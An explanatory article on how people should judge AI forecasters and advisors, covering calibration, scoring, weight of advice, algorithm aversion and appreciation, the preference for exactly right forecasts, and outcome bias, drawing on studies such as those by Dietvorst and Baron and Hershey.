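# How People Should Judge the Reliability of AI Forecasts and Advisors

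## What it means for a forecast to be reliable

A forecast is an estimate of something nobody can check yet, such as who will win an election, how many cars a company will deliver this quarter, or whether a new product will pay for itself. People have long taken forecasts from pollsters, analysts, bookmakers and weather services, and now also take them from AI systems, mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents probabilities and written reasoning from three commercial AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) alongside probabilities from surveyed experts and an online crowd.

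An AI forecaster gives probabilities or estimates for future events. An AI advisor is any AI system that a person consults before making a decision, whether or not it gives numbers. An ordinary chatbot becomes an advisor when someone asks it whether to change jobs or wait for mortgage rates to fall. Both forecasters and advisors will often be wrong because much of the future is hard for anyone to predict, so judging their reliability takes more than counting mistakes.

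### From a question to a probability

A forecast needs a question precise enough to score. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end the common cold and similar infections would succeed. "Succeed" is too vague, so he asked for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. A forecaster also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that settle what counts as a yes. In this case, a yes could require halving either the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year, and these may deserve different probabilities.

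FutureSearch's system used three subagents, helper programs that each researched part of the question. After five minutes and $8 in fees, it returned a forecast of 7% and a list of 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (a person selected for exceptional accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question's wording. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the three may share sources and blind spots, and the outcome is fourteen years away.

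The instructions behind such a number can be simple. The forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament in spring 2026 in which 173 bots forecast questions such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus gave its own bots the question, some background, the resolution criteria, the fine print, a summary of recent news and the date. Before answering, the model had to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt included a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly, and the model had to give a percentage on the last line.

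A single run of this procedure is unstable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten agents on each question. Each agent searches the news on its own and chooses later searches based on earlier results. Their answers differ because an agent may miss a key article or rely on the wrong base rate (how often events of this kind usually happen), and because language models are partly random. Averaging the ten forecasts worked better than picking one. Having another model read all ten and set a final number did worse than the plain average, because that model gave outliers too much weight. A supervisor model with a narrower job did help. It identified where the agents disagreed, searched for facts that would settle the disagreement, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the correction.

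Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event that should get 85%. The last step of their system therefore uses a fixed formula to move each probability away from 50%, which turns 60% into about 67% and 80% into about 92%. The formula makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) observes that search, reasoning, aggregation and some correction of this kind recur across such systems. It is less clear how much each part contributes. In *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, Metaculus' survey of bot makers from the spring tournament, none of 33 design features had a statistically significant link to a bot's score. Bots that pushed their probabilities towards the extremes tended, if anything, to score lower, which is the opposite of the Bridgewater result.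 The comparison included only about 40 bots, so neither finding is strong evidence.

### Prose, single values and probabilities

An AI advisor usually answers in sentences. Alongside its 7% forecast, FutureSearch's system called halving the rate of colds "an extraordinarily high bar". Without the number, one reader might take that phrase to mean a 1% chance and another a 20% chance. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, said at a conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Part of the appeal of such phrases is that a forecaster who uses them is hard to prove wrong.

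Prose is still useful because it gives reasons, and a person who knows that one of them is false can discount the conclusion. Some advice also has no outcome to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. Only the predictions in that advice, such as whether a new job will last or how much a move will cost, can prove accurate or inaccurate.

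A numerical forecast can be a point estimate, a probability or a range. A point estimate is a single best value, such as "the company will deliver 400,000 cars". It will almost always be off by some amount, and on its own it doesn't show how large the error is likely to be. A probability applies to a definite event, such as "there is a 70% chance that deliveries exceed 380,000". A range gives a lower and an upper value for the figure. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting, requires AI systems to give both, along with a middle value. If a forecaster calls its ranges 80% ranges, about eight in ten of them should contain the true figure.

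People easily confuse these forms. A 70% chance of winning an election means a 30% chance of losing it. It is not a prediction of 70% of the vote or a hedged prediction of victory.

### Uncertainty that no forecaster can remove

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) compared the roll of a fair die, which nobody can guess correctly more than one time in six on average, with the return of a comet, which anyone with the right equations can predict. They used the comparison to ask what it means when a prediction about society fails. The forecaster may have had poor data or a poor model, or the event may have been more like the die roll, in which case even a perfect forecaster would often have missed. The second explanation involves irreducible uncertainty, which is the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict from the information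 available at the time.

A forecast of 50% can be a good one. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave the two candidates exactly even chances, and some commentators accused forecasters of giving up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, responds with the example of Las Vegas bookmakers, who offer even odds when two teams look evenly matched because that is their best estimate.

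The words "available at the time" matter in the definition. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information used to predict it, and that nobody can know whether predictions have reached the limit of accuracy. A person's vote at the next election, for example, is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. So "it was unpredictable" is sometimes a fair defence of a forecaster, but people can rarely prove it.

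### Calibration and discrimination

If it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days given that forecast. But the forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella, because they are the same on wet days and dry days.

A second forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain before every wet day and 80% before every dry day. This forecaster is very badly calibrated, since it never rains on the days given 80%, but has perfect discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Anyone who noticed the pattern could read 90% as "rain" and 80% as "dry" and always be right. Poor calibration can often be corrected by adjusting the probabilities in this way, as the Bridgewater system does in its last step. Such adjustments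 cannot supply discrimination, which has to come from better information or better reasoning.

*Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, uses "reliability" to mean only calibration, so a forecaster who announces 30% every day counts as fully reliable if the event happens on 30% of days. In ordinary speech, a reliable forecast is one that a person can act on, which requires both calibration and the ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones. Scoring rules for probabilities combine both into a single number.

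Real systems can show the same split. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of how widely posts would spread on Twitter. On average, its predictions matched the outcomes almost exactly, but it explained only about a third of the variation between posts. They took this as a sign that chance plays a large part. Their own model, with richer data, did better but still explained less than half. Some of what had looked like chance was probably missing information, which is Yan and Rahal's point. We don't know how much of the rest is chance.

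### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

In 2016 Silver's model gave Donald Trump roughly a 30% chance of winning the US presidency, and Trump won. Many people counted this as a failed forecast, but Big Think quotes Silver calling it "a highly successful application of modeling", because other commentators had given Trump no chance. The result alone could not show whether 30% was the right figure, since events with a 30% chance happen often.

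The arithmetic is starker with several forecasts. Take a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten independent events, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11, \qquad 1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

There is about an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will fail. The average is two failures, and roughly one such set in three will have three or more. Someone who loses faith at the first miss will therefore usually lose faith in a forecaster who has done nothing wrong.

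A bad forecaster can also look good by luck. Suppose another forecaster says 80% for each of ten events when the true chance is only 60%. Eight or more of the events will still happen about one time in six, and the record will look fine. If the events are linked, as when all ten forecasts depend on the same election, ten outcomes may give little more information than one.

A single outcome is still some evidence. If one forecaster gave Trump a 30% chance of winning and another gave him 1%, his victory favours the first by thirty to one. But one outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% and the event happened, or 100% and it didn't.

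### Three questions about error

People who ask whether an AI forecaster is any good tend to run three questions together:

- How often does the system err?
- Could anyone err less?
- Does the system err less than the person asking?

Suppose a system picks the winner in 60% of close tennis matches. If the best bookmakers manage 62%, hardly anyone could do much better. Someone who manages 52% alone should still listen to the system even though it misses 40% of the time, because they would miss 48%.

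How often a system is wrong depends heavily on what people ask it. Alexander notes that "85% right" means nothing without knowing how hard the questions were, since anybody can predict that the sun will rise. *Forecast verification* gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is a forecast of high quality but little value.

Whether anyone could err less is the hardest of the three to settle. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that trained people are already close to the limit of irreducible error in forecasting events such as elections, so AI will not meaningfully outperform them. An AI system that clearly outperformed trained people would prove them wrong, but if AI levelled off at the human standard, we still wouldn't know whether it had reached the limit or its methods had stalled.

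It is easier to compare an AI's forecasts with those of the person asking, and for most users the AI already forecasts better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, reports that by October 2025 language models forecast better than the average member of the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were level with elite human forecasters on that benchmark. However, an average can mislead in a particular case. A founder who knows that her main supplier is about to fail has information about her company that no search tool will find.

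### Giving advice its due weight

Researchers study the use of advice with a simple arrangement, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces from research on human advice to research on AI. A "judge" makes an estimate, receives an estimate from an "advisor", and may then revise. Weight of advice measures how far the judge moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

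In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a judge who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155 has moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it outright. The average in such studies is commonly 0.2 to 0.3, so people mostly stay near their first estimates.

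Reliance in this sense is behaviour, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that the two can diverge, since a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. Under-reliance means giving advice less weight than its reliability warrants, and over-reliance means giving it more. The founder over-relies if she accepts an AI's optimistic forecast unchanged, despite what she knows about her supplier. A casual fan under-relies when overruling the tennis system on a hunch.

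Many experiments use a cruder test that counts each acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and each rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this penalizes people for what they could not have known. Someone who acts on a sound forecast that an event is 80% likely has made no mistake if the event doesn't happen. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, which fits forecasting much better.

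Case-by-case counts can still reveal a pattern when there are enough of them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on only 9.7%. They had some sense of when to object, since they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But they followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice on only about 64% of trials, and would have reached 75% by always accepting the advice.

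## Why people prefer a chance of being exactly right to a smaller average error

Suppose one app's bus arrival predictions are always off by four minutes, while another's are exactly right half the time and off by twelve minutes the other half. The first app has the smaller average error, four minutes compared with six. But someone who hates being wrong, and doesn't much mind by how much, will prefer the second. Psychologists have found this preference in many experiments, and it helps explain why people reject forecasts that are better than their own.

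### From losing money to missing the mark

The idea comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge a result as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as the money they have now, rather than by their total wealth. Their sensitivity diminishes as gains and losses grow, so the step from losing nothing to losing $100 feels bigger than the step from losing $1,000 to losing $1,100. They are also loss-averse, meaning that they feel a $100 loss more strongly than a $100 gain. And they give small probabilities too much weight (probability weighting), which is one reason people buy lottery tickets.

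Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the curve of how people value gains and losses as "concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains". Because the curve is convex for losses, each extra dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. A certain loss of $500 can therefore feel worse than a 50% chance of losing $1,000, and many people will gamble to avoid it.

The natural reference point for a forecast is perfection, so people count every error as a loss. They also have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that they mind the first unit of error most and each further unit less. This favours gambling on a chance of being exactly right, even when the average error is larger.

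Researchers have tested this part of prospect theory directly on forecast errors, and there is also some evidence about reference points. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They then stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They compared the algorithm with a target when they should have compared it with themselves. Loss aversion is only an analogy here, because it concerns losses weighed against gains, and when the reference point is perfection, no forecast can count as a gain. Probability weighting might well affect how people choose between forecasters, but these experiments did not isolate it.

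### Why people leave the best possible algorithm as noise grows

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people often avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform human forecasters. Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti looked for a reason in nine studies with 4,820 participants, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020).

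Researchers varied how much chance affected the outcomes participants had to predict. Some outcomes followed from an equation and others were random, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*. Anyone who knows the equation can forecast the first kind perfectly, but nobody can when chance plays a part. Participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. According to Chicago Booth, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its odds of a perfect forecast fell as uncertainty rose. The same would be true of any forecaster. Even so, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty increased.

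This happened even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average. Their belief that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect mattered more.

Distrust of machines could explain part of that result, so other experiments that offered a choice between two models are a useful check. When both models did equally well on average, participants preferred the one that was more likely to be exactly or almost exactly right, although it also had a higher risk of large errors. They would also pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

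Noise can reverse a person's choice between an algorithm and a human forecaster. Suppose a person's dissatisfaction with a forecast equals the square root of its error, so an error of 4 is only twice as dissatisfying as an error of 1. In a task with little noise, the algorithm is always off by 1, and the person believes a human will be off by 0 or 6 with equal chance. Their expected dissatisfaction is 1 with the algorithm and about 1.2 with the human, so they choose the algorithm. In a noisier task, the algorithm is always off by 4, and the person believes a human will be off by 0 or 12 with equal chance. Their expected dissatisfaction is now 2 with the algorithm and about 1.7 with the human, so they choose the human, even though they expect the human's average error to be 6.

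| | Algorithm's mean error | Human's mean error | Algorithm's penalty | Human's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 1 | 3 | $\sqrt{1} = 1.00$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{6} \approx 1.22$ |
| High noise | 4 | 6 | $\sqrt{4} = 2.00$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{12} \approx 1.73$ |

This person chooses the lower penalty, so they use the algorithm in the first task and the human in the second, even though the human's mean error is two units larger in both. The extra noise in the second task has removed the algorithm's chance of coming close, but the person still imagines that the human might be exactly right.

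The example depends on that belief as much as on the square root. If the person thought the human would be exactly right less than about 42% of the time in the noisy task, and off by 12 otherwise, the algorithm would again have the lower penalty. When much of the uncertainty is irreducible, nobody has close to a 42% chance of hitting the exact value, so the human's advantage is usually imaginary. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) traces the idea that people hold such beliefs to Einhorn, who proposed in 1986 that people expect algorithms to err but believe humans are capable of perfection.

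Dietvorst and Bharti concluded that people may refuse even the best possible algorithm in fields such as investing and medicine. If so, better technology alone won't solve the problem. An AI that forecast share prices as accurately as anyone ever could would still miss constantly, and people who wanted exact answers would keep looking for them elsewhere.

### Which single number people choose

The 2020 studies were mostly about choosing a forecaster. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 further studies, many of them about how people choose a forecast. Anyone who has to give a single number must pick one point from a spread of possible outcomes, and the best point depends on how much errors of different sizes matter. A penalty function describes this by assigning a cost to each size of error. The best guess, $\hat{y}$, is the one with the lowest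 expected penalty:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{g}{\arg\min} \sum_{y} p(y)\, P(|y - g|)$$

For each possible guess $g$, the forecaster takes the penalty $P$ for the distance between $g$ and each outcome $y$, multiplies it by that outcome's probability $p(y)$, and adds up the results.

In Dietvorst's main example, a flower has five petals, and any number of them may have spots. Participants saw how many spotted petals each of the first 35 flowers had. The mean was 3.2, the median (the middle value) was 4, and the mode (the most common value) was 5. Each of these is the right forecast under a different penalty:

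- The mean, 3.2, is best if the penalty is the square of the error, because squaring makes large errors very costly.
- The median, 4, is best if the penalty is the error itself, so that each unit costs the same.
- The mode, 5, is best if only an exact hit counts.

The forecast that minimizes squared error is 3.2 spotted petals, which can't be exactly right because no flower can have 3.2 spotted petals. When about 250 participants were asked to predict the next flower, 68% gave an answer within half a petal of 5.

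Dietvorst found the same tendency in other prediction tasks. One flight most often left at 6:10 but sometimes left much later, with a mean departure time just after 6:18 and a median of 6:13. Even so, 41% of participants predicted a time within half a minute of 6:10. For the next customer rating of a phone charger that averaged about 3.9 stars, 63% predicted about five stars. Participants also predicted how many days a week office workers bought lunch. The workers' most common answers were 0 and 5, and the mean was 2.43. About 61% of participants predicted a value close to 0 or 5, which risked the largest possible error.

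This preference does not seem to come from an inability to work out an average. The results barely changed when Dietvorst counted only participants who had estimated the mean accurately. People who did better on a short test of numerical skill were also more likely to predict a mode. In the lunch study, 70% of those who answered all three test questions correctly predicted a mode, against 33% of the 15 people who answered none correctly. And when participants only had to choose among three models that predicted 3.2, 4 and 5 spotted petals, 61% chose the model that predicted 5 and 13% chose the one that predicted 3.2.

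People also prefer forecasts that could come true exactly. In another study, participants predicted a restaurant critic's next rating. When all the critic's past ratings were whole numbers, 95% predicted a whole number. When they all ended in a half, such as 3.5 stars, 86% predicted another half. So participants were drawn to possible outcomes rather than to round numbers.

In two studies, the first unit of error lowered expected happiness with a prediction more than any later unit did. In one, participants imagined predicting five spotted petals and rated how happy they would be with their performance as the error grew from zero to five. On a nine-point scale, the first unit of error lowered their happiness by 2.30 points, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.95. In the other, participants rated how a man named Jim would feel about his bet on a die. The first unit lowered the rating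 by 5.25 points, and each later unit lowered it by at most 0.20. The sharper drop makes sense because a guess about a die roll is conventionally either right or wrong.

These preferences also affect how to interpret people's forecasts. Dietvorst gives the example of students who predicted that they would live ten years longer than average, which an earlier researcher took as evidence of a self-serving bias. But in the United States in 2015, the mean age at death was 78.9 and the most common age (the mode) was 87. The students may have been predicting the mode rather than the mean, in which case their predictions were fairly accurate.

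### Choosing a model when money is at stake

Preferences about imaginary flowers might disappear once errors cost money, so Dietvorst ran experiments with real bonuses. In each one, about 500 people watched two models make predictions and then chose which model would determine their bonus.

In the first experiment, one model was exactly right in eight of nine trials and off by 9 in the other. The second model was off by 1 in eight trials and by 8 in the other, so its total squared error was lower (72 against 81). Both models paid the same on average, and 87% of participants chose the first. In the next experiment, the model with the lower squared error paid more on average, but 87% again chose the other one. By the payment formula, that choice cost them about six cents on an average bonus of a little over a dollar.

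These two results can't show that people would accept a larger average error for a better chance of being exactly right, because the more popular model in each experiment also had the smaller average error (1.0 against about 1.8 in the first, and about 2.3 against 3.2 in the second). Someone who gave every unit of error equal weight would have made the same choice. The results do show that most people don't judge models by squared error.

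Another experiment compared two models with the same average error. Participants tried to predict the output of a "number machine" from three inputs. The machine randomly added 1 to the result or subtracted 1 from it. In 20 practice trials, participants made their own predictions and then saw a model's prediction and the correct answer. Half the participants saw a model that ignored the random part and was always off by 1. The other half saw a model that guessed the random part, so it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest. Each unit of error took ten cents off a one-dollar bonus, so either model's predictions would earn 90 cents on average.

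When a model's forecasts were always off by 1, 36% of participants relied on it. Adding a coin toss to the forecasts made them sometimes exactly right but no more accurate on average, and 51% of participants then relied on the model. This result, obtained with money at stake, is the cleanest evidence that people value exactly right forecasts for their own sake.

It also shows that this preference doesn't explain many of the refusals to use the model. Participants' predictions in practice were off by 1.77 on average, compared with 1.00 for the model, and only 11 of the 501 participants outperformed it. Nearly half still refused the model that was sometimes perfect. They must have had some other reason, such as a general reluctance to hand over the decision or too much faith in their own next attempt.

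People's preference for exact hits has limits. In another of the experiments, 92% chose a model that was always off by 1 over one that was perfect in two trials out of ten but off by 4 or 8 in the rest, even though the expected payments were equal. So most people do distinguish small misses from large ones, and "exactly" overstates what they want. They seem to want a good chance of being right or close to it.

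### Reading a probability as a yes or a no

All of these errors vary in size. A forecast of 5 spotted petals, for example, can miss by one petal or by four. But a single event either happens or doesn't, so a forecast of 70% can't match the result exactly. People can still feel that such a forecast was exactly right if they read anything above 50% as "yes" and anything below it as "no". Read this way, Nate Silver's 30% chance for Donald Trump in 2016 was a "no", and it was counted as a failure when Trump won.

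Experiments confirm that people often judge single probabilities this way, but their judgments also depend on how the forecast is worded. In one experiment, 112 American participants read about a student who predicted the result of a football game between two universities. Some read that University A had a 70% chance of winning, and others that University B had a 30% chance. The two statements mean the same thing, since the game could not end in a draw. University B won. Among those who had read the 70% version, 52% called the forecast "wrong", compared with 21% of those who had read the 30% version. Participants also rated the 30% version as more accurate, at 4.9 versus 3.3 on a nine-point scale.

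If people strictly read anything above 50% as "yes" and anything below it as "no", they would have called both versions wrong, because a 30% chance for University B is a "no" and University B won, but most of them didn't. They seem to have noticed which team the forecast named and given it some credit when that team won, whatever the number. A similar experiment about an election found the same pattern of accuracy ratings. The 50% line therefore explains only part of how people judge forecasts. About half of the people who read the 70% version did not call it wrong, so many people can accept that an unlikely result doesn't make a forecast mistaken.

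People who mark forecasts only as right or wrong lose most of the information in them. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, another gives 95% to each, and seven of the ten happen. Both get seven out of ten, even though the first was well calibrated and the second was far too confident. Scores based on squared error distinguish between them.

This kind of marking also punishes forecasters most where the future is least predictable, since even a perfect forecaster will be marked "wrong" four times in ten on favourites with a 60% chance. Something similar happened when Dietvorst and Bharti made their tasks noisier, but this is only an analogy, because their studies measured how people react to errors in estimates, and a 60% forecast isn't off by a number of units when the favourite loses.

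People can also treat ranges as either right or wrong. In experiments, participants judged all outcomes inside a wide range as equally well predicted, but judged the same outcomes as errors if they fell outside a narrower range. A reader who wants the forecast to be right will still see a value just outside an 80% range as an error, even though it may be unsurprising.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

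Forecasts usually matter because people act on them, and people also judge those actions by their results. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better because it turned out well, even when the result adds no information about whether the decision was wise.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 in the version where the patient survived and −0.05 in the version where he died, although the risk was 8% in both.

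Across the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The same students rated both versions of each case, some distance apart in the questionnaire, and many remembered their earlier answers. They gave equal ratings in 46% of the pairs, rated the successful version higher in 44%, and rated the failed version higher in 9%. Students who were asked in the later studies said outcomes shouldn't count, but outcomes still influenced their ratings.

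Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each person saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. FORRT's database of repeated studies lists the replication as successful in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

Learning from outcomes can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey compare it to drawing cards. Each draw helps someone estimate how many red cards are in a deck, unless they already know it is an ordinary deck and put each card back. Similarly, a bad result is a reasonable clue about the quality of a decision when an observer can't see what the decision-maker knew. The bias appears when people already have all the relevant information and still let the result change their opinion.

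Most users of an AI advisor see a recommendation and perhaps a probability, but they can't easily check whether the system missed an important article or chose a poor base rate. If its advice turns out badly, they have some reason to trust it less, though one bad result is rarely decisive.

Hindsight makes this harder. Baron and Hershey describe earlier experiments in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people who knew how an event had turned out to estimate what probability others would have given that outcome without knowing it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who didn't know. After a failed product launch, a user may therefore feel that the failure was foreseeable and blame the AI for missing it. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues suggest that managers hesitate to use AI when uncertainty is high partly because the best available choice can look wrong afterwards.

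### How well the explanation holds up

People's forecasts, their ratings of errors and their choices between models provide evidence of diminishing sensitivity to error. Its cause is less clear. Dietvorst lists several possibilities and doubts that any one of them explains every result. Large errors may be harder to tell apart, just as one extra candle is harder to notice in a bright room than in a dark one. People may also remember a forecaster's record only roughly, as "right", "close" or "way off". They may have learned from contests and exams that only the best answer earns a reward, or they may assume that anyone who asks for a prediction wants the likeliest outcome.

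If people choose the riskier forecaster because of poor memory, a written record of an AI forecaster's errors should help. But if they care more about exact hits, they could read that record and still make the same choice. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the flower study had all the information on the screen when they made their predictions.

The exact shape of the penalty is also unsettled. Dietvorst illustrates it by raising the error to some power, so that a power of 2 gives squared error, 1 gives the error itself and ½ gives the square root. In the flower example, the square root isn't steep enough near zero to make 5 the best guess. The best guess stays at 4 until the power falls to about 0.22. But a person would need a power below about 0.13 to prefer the model that was perfect twice in ten trials and far off in the rest. Since 68% predicted about 5 spotted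 petals and 92% rejected the sometimes perfect model, at least 60% of people would need a power in the narrow band between 0.13 and 0.22 for this formula to explain both results. It seems more likely that the penalty changes with the task or has some other shape. The square root in the example with the algorithm and the human is therefore only an illustration.

At least one survey seems to conflict with Dietvorst's findings. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a representative survey about how many errors people would accept from algorithms in areas such as credit scoring. It found no sign of diminishing sensitivity to additional errors, and no link between people's appetite for risk and the number of errors they would accept. This suggests that Dietvorst's findings may not carry over to yes-or-no judgments, which include many of the questions people put to AI forecasters.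 It doesn't flatly contradict them, because the survey concerned the number of errors and his studies concerned their size.

The participants in Dietvorst's 2025 studies were laypeople recruited online who made single predictions for small bonuses. Dietvorst notes that people who set a policy for many predictions may think differently from people who want one good prediction now. A supermarket buyer who orders stock every day for years, for example, might care much more about the average. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that he had not studied how the preference varies between types of algorithm. He suspected that people might give a machine-learning system more credit than a fixed formula with an identical record, because they know that it can improve and may therefore think it more likely to make a near-perfect forecast. If he is right, the preference for exactness could sometimes lead people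 to trust modern AI too much, as well as too little.

### When it makes sense to aim for an exact hit

Sometimes only an exactly right guess is rewarded. If an office sweepstake gives the whole prize to whoever guesses a baby's exact birth date, the best entry is the most likely date, and the guess's average error doesn't matter. The same is true of a bet on the exact score of a football match. A person with one daily train to catch has a similar problem, since missing it by a minute is as bad as missing it by an hour. In such cases, it is not irrational to prefer a forecaster who is more often exactly right but has a larger average error.

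In other situations, larger errors do more harm. A shop that orders 50 loaves too many loses more than one that orders five too many. Chicago Booth gives the example of managers who reject a superior algorithm's forecast of product demand because they hope a person will get it exactly right. Over many quarters, their forecasts are less accurate on average, and they may hold unnecessary inventory as a result. With a dangerous drug, doubling the error in a dose may do far more than twice the harm, so avoiding large errors matters even more.

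Designers of forecasting systems can sometimes give users a better chance of an exactly right forecast with little loss of accuracy. Dietvorst notes that football fans may prefer to hear that a team will win by 3 points rather than 2.48, because scores are whole numbers and three-point wins are much more common than two-point wins. Rounding to 3 changes the forecast by only about half a point. In the number-machine experiment, more people used the model that was sometimes perfect, which raised their earnings because most of them would otherwise have relied on their own, worse predictions. But that model was designed to have the same average error as the other model. If designers have to accept larger errors to get more exact hits, users may prefer the system even though they lose money by using it.

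An error of constant size is also easier to plan around. Someone who knows that the first bus app is always off by four minutes, in either direction, can get to the stop four minutes before the predicted time and never miss the bus. With the app that is exactly right half the time, they would have to get there twelve minutes before the predicted time to be equally safe.

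## When people trust AI advice too little and when too much

People reject forecasts that are better than their own partly because they want a forecast to be exactly right. But in experiments from 2026, people often followed a chatbot that was wrong every time.

Researchers use "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to use algorithms and "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Both terms describe a preference for one source over another, not whether people give the advice the weight its reliability warrants. A person can therefore show algorithm appreciation and still rely on the advice too little.

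### Losing faith after seeing a mistake

The best-known evidence of aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In one, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read real applications from past students and forecast how well each student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

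One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each student had done. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well as the results, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

The model's forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by about 27. Relying on the model would have earned people an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. But those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had just watched it outperform them. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly put them off their own forecasts.

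A gap of five percentiles might be hard to notice, so the researchers also tried a task with a much bigger gap. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their average error was nearly twice the model's (more than 8 ranks, compared with a little over 4). Seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose it. Among those who had seen it outperform the human forecasts, the drop could have been due to chance in the first study, with 410 participants, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036.

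Even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own, people were less likely to choose the model after seeing it err, so pride is not the whole explanation either.

It is reasonable to think less of a model after learning that it is often off by 22 percentiles, especially for someone who expected near-perfection. The mistake was not holding the human forecaster to the same standard. Participants who had seen the model perform were, on average, about equally confident in the model and the human. Most people with equal confidence in both chose the human, and most would use the model only if it seemed clearly better.

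### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), found the opposite preference. They measured the weight of advice in three tasks. Everyone doing a task got the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

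| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled as an algorithm's | Weight when labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The gap was 0.42 in the photograph task and 0.44 in the attraction task, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between people). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In another experiment, 39 of 52 people who could choose their advisor picked the algorithm over another participant.

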